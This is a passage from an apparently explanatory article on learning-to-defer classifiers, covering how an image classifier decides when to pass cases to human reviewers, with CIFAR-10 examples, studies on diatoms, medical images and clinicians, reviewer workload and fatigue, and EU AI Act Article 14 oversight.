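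2. Give the network eleven outputs, ten for the classes and one for deferral. Softmax turns them into $p_1$ to $p_{10}$ and $p_{\text{defer}}$.
3. Train the network to minimise

$$L = -\ln p_y - \mathbb{1}[a = y] \ln p_{\text{defer}}$$

4. For a new image, defer if $p_{\text{defer}}$ is at least as large as every class output. Otherwise, give the image the class with the largest output.

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[a = y]$ is 1 when the person was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a high output on the correct class, and the second rewards a high deferral output on images the person labelled correctly.

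Suppose that class $k$ has a true probability of $\eta_k$ for an image and the person has a probability $\alpha$ of being right. The outputs that minimise the expected loss are

$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1 + \alpha}, \qquad p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{\alpha}{1 + \alpha}$$

The network therefore defers when $\alpha$ is at least as large as the highest class probability. If "cat" has a probability of 0.8 and the person is right 95% of the time on such images, the outputs are 0.41 for "cat" and 0.49 for deferral, so the person gets the image. If the person is right only 70% of the time, the outputs are 0.47 and 0.41, so the classifier labels it. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 would defer the image in both cases.

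This version includes no fee for human review. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a fee for each consultation, whether or not the expert is right.

This form of training needs a recorded human answer for every training image, but CIFAR-10H covers only the 10,000 test images. At four seconds per image, a person would need about 56 hours to provide answers for the 50,000 training images. Mou and colleagues simulated these answers instead.

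### Images missing from the records

The loss compares the person with the classifier only on the images in the records. If those are all CIFAR-10 photographs, training never evaluates the deferral output on a house number. The network's deferral output for a house number is then a guess, because training gave no evidence of how accurate either the classifier or the person is on such images.

Feature collapse can make the estimates of class probability and human accuracy both wrong. Suppose a house number's features fall among those of clear trucks, for which the records support a class probability of 0.99 and a human accuracy of 0.97. The network will then label the house number "truck", although any reviewer would have seen the mistake. More records of trucks would not fix this. Records of house numbers would help if "none of these" was a possible answer, but they might not help with other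 kinds of unfamiliar images.

Pearson's master's thesis, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), proposes two remedies. One adjusts the classifier's probabilities according to how dense the training data are around an input. The other uses density to estimate epistemic uncertainty, then uses that estimate to decide whether to send the input to a learning-to-defer method or straight to a person. Pearson reports that both beat existing methods, particularly when the data changed, but the tests used bank-fraud records and synthetic experts.

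The second remedy would suit the CIFAR-10 system well. A density score such as DDU's could send images of house numbers directly to reviewers, and a learned rule could divide the familiar photographs between the classifier and people. The density score would still need to be good, because the learned rule doesn't protect against house numbers that the score misses.

### Several reviewers

With several reviewers, the system has to choose whether to ask and whom. The best option has the lowest expected loss, including any fee. In this invented example, the fee is 0.05 for a general reviewer and 0.20 for a specialist.

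| Image | Classifier | General reviewer | Specialist | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear truck | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.20 | Classifier |
| Cat-or-dog smudge | 0.50 | 0.40 + 0.05 | 0.10 + 0.20 | Specialist |
| House number | 1.00 | 0.02 + 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.20 | General reviewer |

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) developed training losses for this problem. The single-stage form trains the classifier and the routing rule together. The two-stage form takes an already trained classifier, counts it as one of the experts, and trains only the routing rule, which is more practical for an operator who already has a working classifier.

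Mao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, minimising their training loss finds a rule with no deferral loss if the model can represent one. Earlier losses for several experts lacked this guarantee in important cases. The guarantee requires every image to have an option that is both right and free, which is rare with fallible, paid reviewers. Mao and colleagues therefore also proved bounds for some of their losses that do not need this assumption.

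The set of available reviewers can also change. In the system that Dang and colleagues studied, it can change with every input, and the system learns only whether the label or expert it chose was right. It sometimes has to choose at random to learn about the other options. With ten labels, two reviewers and random choices on 6% of images, 5% of all images would get a random label. That would be hard to justify in medicine, although an operator could restrict the random choices to reviewers.

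Dang and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the system's total loss can exceed that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. For $T$ images, the limit grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the limit per image shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many images. The proof assumes that the scoring rule is linear and that the probabilities of the correct labels do not drift.

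### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Most learning-to-defer methods assume that a person's accuracy stays constant. Mou and colleagues compared each CIFAR-10H worker's first hundred answers with the second hundred and found that accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 people, under 1% of the workers. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks. Large declines were rare, but each session lasted only about 15 minutes.

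They then simulated reviewers from the accuracy curves of three of these 18 people. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images, and then their accuracy dropped sharply. Another briefly fell to about 15% accuracy and then recovered.

For the reviewer with the sharp decline, ordinary learning to defer gave a combined accuracy of 90.4%. A version that also tracked how far into the session the reviewer was and the reviewer's recent results reached 93.7%. The gains for the other two reviewers were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When the researchers replayed the three workers' real answers, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points). With only 200 answers per person, however, the smallest gain was not statistically clear.

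Most of the benefit came from having learned each person's usual pattern in advance. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. The benefit may be smaller for a new reviewer, whose pattern isn't yet known. Tracking a person's accuracy helps only if it is sometimes above the classifier's and sometimes below it, because otherwise the better choice for a given image never changes.

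### Diatoms under the microscope

Diatoms are microscopic algae that biologists use to judge water quality. In *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026) tested deferral on 35,447 images of 759 taxa, mostly species. Specialists who can identify diatoms are scarce, so it is realistic to have a classifier handle the routine cases and defer the rest to them.

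They trained a ResNet-18 on 25,522 of the images and used another 2,835 to correct its overconfidence and choose a threshold. The correction divided all class scores by 2.12. The system labelled an image only if its softmax confidence was at least the threshold of 0.934.

This gave a coverage of 66.2% on the 7,090 test images. Macro-F1, which balances missed and false identifications and weights every taxon equally, was 90.35% over all test images and 99.01% on the accepted ones. N'gadi and colleagues do not report the error rate on the accepted images, and an F1 of 99.01% does not mean 0.99% of the labels were wrong. The system deferred every test image of some rare taxa, so the score on accepted images presumably leaves those taxa out.

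The remaining 33.8%, or about 2,400 images, would go to specialists. At thirty seconds per image, reviewing them would take about 20 hours, compared with 59 hours for the whole test set. The classifier was 95% accurate overall, so it made about 355 mistakes. Even if the system deferred all of them, at least 85% of the deferred images already had the correct label. The extra review may be worthwhile for protecting rare species, but a threshold that defers fewer images could be better for a survey that only needs the common ones.

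N'gadi and colleagues had no specialist review the deferred images. They note that experts can disagree about the same specimen, particularly if it is small or badly preserved. They also used softmax confidence as their score, so the study supports deferral by uncertainty in general more than deferral by epistemic uncertainty.

### Medical images

Much of the work on medical deferral concerns segmentation, in which a model labels each pixel of an image. In 2020, Jungo and Reyes studied how uncertainty thresholds affect outlines of brain lesions, and Mehrtash and colleagues tested deferral with Monte Carlo dropout on prostate scans. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), Maganti cites both studies and applies several deferral rules to blood vessels in retinal photographs.

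The best combination deferred 25% of pixels and lowered the error rate on the accepted pixels by about 80%. Since there were also fewer accepted pixels, they contained only about 15% of the original mistakes. This combination measured uncertainty by running the model on six flipped or rotated copies of an image and comparing the outputs. This method separated wrong pixels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes.

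The result carried over fairly well to images from other collections, where the AUROC stayed above 0.83 although the outlines became less accurate. But a doctor cannot easily review a quarter of a picture's pixels when they are scattered across it. Maganti acknowledges this problem, and no doctor took part in the test.

Mou and colleagues studied deferring individual findings on chest X-rays to a simulated radiologist, using 224,316 images. Tracking how the radiologist's accuracy changed during each day raised the average AUROC for the findings from 0.792 to 0.837. The researchers took the pattern of fatigue from a real study of hospital reports but doubled the size of its fluctuations to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the result can't be used to predict the size of the gain in a hospital.

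### Telling people that a model deferred

All of these simulations assume that people answer a deferred case as they would have without a model. Two experiments with real participants tested this assumption.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. On the researchers' balanced data, individual volunteers had been 96.1% accurate and the model 97.2%. Choosing the correct answer whenever the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to 99.4%, so the model and the volunteers often made different mistakes.

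Each participant judged 80 images that the model had deferred. For 20 of them, the screen gave no information about the model. For the others, it showed that the model had deferred, what the model predicted, or both. People were more accurate when they learned that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction, possibly because the deferral message prompted them to look more carefully.

The researchers had chosen the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Its predictions were therefore no better than a coin toss, so following them could not help. The case for hiding predictions is weaker when the model is usually right on the images it defers, as it was for the diatoms.

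In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a harmful effect. They gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three common causes, each treated differently. The clinicians first worked alone. Then one group saw all the model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

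On the conditions where the model was likely to mislead, treatment accuracy was 62% without it and 50% when clinicians saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment when they saw the deferral message than when they worked alone. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

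In this experiment, the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. No real uncertainty score is that accurate, so the experiment measures how people react to deferral but does not show how well a complete system would perform.

The two results differ partly because participants in the Serengeti experiment answered one yes-or-no question, while the clinicians saw predictions for some conditions and not for others. An operator of the CIFAR-10 system should test the wording with its own reviewers.

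| Study | Who handled the deferred cases |
|---|---|
| N'gadi and colleagues, diatoms | Nobody; scores cover accepted images only |
| Maganti, retinal vessels | Nobody; scores cover accepted pixels only |
| Pearson, bank fraud | Synthetic experts |
| Mou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Simulated reviewers, plus recorded answers from three workers |
| Bondi and colleagues, wildlife | People who received different messages about the model |
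| Jabbour and colleagues, respiratory failure | Clinicians, some of whom saw a deferral message |

### Five hours of review a day

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day, defers 6% of them, and each review takes thirty seconds. Reviewers then have 600 images and need 18,000 seconds, or five hours. The total changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Situation | Reviews a day | Hours |
|---|---|---|
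| 6% deferred | 600 | 5.0 |
| 6% deferred, two people check each image | 1,200 | 10.0 |
| OOD share rises to 10%; detector flags 95% of OOD and 5% of ID images | 1,400 | 11.7 |
| 33.8% deferred, as in the diatom study | 3,380 | 28.2 |

These hours don't include breaks or other duties, and they don't measure how long each image waits. At thirty seconds per image, one reviewer can handle 120 an hour. If 100 arrive each hour at random times, and review times vary randomly around that average, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of 2.5 minutes. At 115 an hour, the average wait is 11.5 minutes. Above 120, the queue keeps growing until fewer images arrive or someone else helps.

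The operator has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. Labelling the excess images automatically defeats the purpose of deferral, while holding them may be unsafe if a decision is urgent. If reviewers can take only some of the images, it is best to send those with the largest value of $m(x) - h(x) - c$. House numbers would usually come before smudges, because people can correct them more reliably. Pearson calculates all the assignments together, so that no reviewer receives more cases than they can manage.

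### Fatigue

Five hours of review is twenty times as long as a CIFAR-10H session. In a 2020 study of 197 radiologists that Mou and colleagues cite, readers correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Another study compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions. The two versions generally became less similar over each working day, with a partial recovery around midday. Similarity is only an indirect sign of accuracy, but both studies suggest that one person should not do all five hours without a break.

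Reviewers' accuracy can be checked by mixing in images with known answers, as Peterson and colleagues did after every 20 images. At that rate, 600 reviews need 30 extra images, which take 15 minutes a day. Some of these should be house numbers, so that the check also covers unfamiliar images. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could misuse such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions.

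### Missing context and "unknown" answers

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, describe a system that routes each case by choosing both an expert and a source of extra information, such as a document or an additional measurement, before it sees what the source contains.

A source is worth consulting when it is expected to reduce a given expert's loss by more than the penalty for using it. If retrieving the original photograph carries a penalty of 0.10 and lowers a reviewer's error on the smudge from 0.50 to 0.02, it is worth retrieving. For a house number, the photograph might lower the error only from 0.02 to 0.01, so the reviewer can do without it. Montreuil and colleagues tested their method on fact-checking and on tasks with missing data fields, so its value for image review is still unmeasured.

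CIFAR-10H workers had to choose one of ten labels, so even a worker who recognised a house number could not have given a correct answer. A review form needs a "none of these" button for such images and a "cannot tell" button for smudges. The buttons should be separate because "none of these" settles the case, while "cannot tell" should lead to more information or a second reviewer.

### Retraining on reviewed images

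Reviewed images are useful training data because the classifier was uncertain about them. When a reviewer clearly assigns an image to one of the ten classes, the operator can add it to the training set with that label. The operator can add images of house numbers only after creating a class for digits or a general "other" class.

The classifier's confident mistakes never reach a person, so the reviewed images are not a representative sample of the stream. Retraining only on deferred images does not correct those mistakes. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen accepted images a day would take another 50 minutes and reveal some of them. If the error rate on accepted images is 5%, an estimate from one day would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, so the operator would need to combine results from several days.

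Reviewers' mistakes also enter the training set. Keeping all the answers when several people review an image, instead of only the most common one, is one way to limit the damage. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the full distribution of human answers in CIFAR-10H. Average accuracy on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%, and on a more distant set of photographs from 49.4% to 51.4%. But they had about fifty answers per image, and a working system will usually have one or two.

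Retraining also changes the uncertainty scores, so the operator has to reset the threshold afterwards.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets human oversight rules only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

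The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and stop the system. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which lowered the clinicians' accuracy in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

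Deferral can be one of the oversight measures under Article 14, but it is unlikely to be enough alone. If a reviewer sees only the 600 deferred images, someone must also be able to monitor and correct the automatic labels on the other 9,400. The article does not require a classifier to withhold uncertain labels or send them to a person, and it sets no uncertainty threshold.
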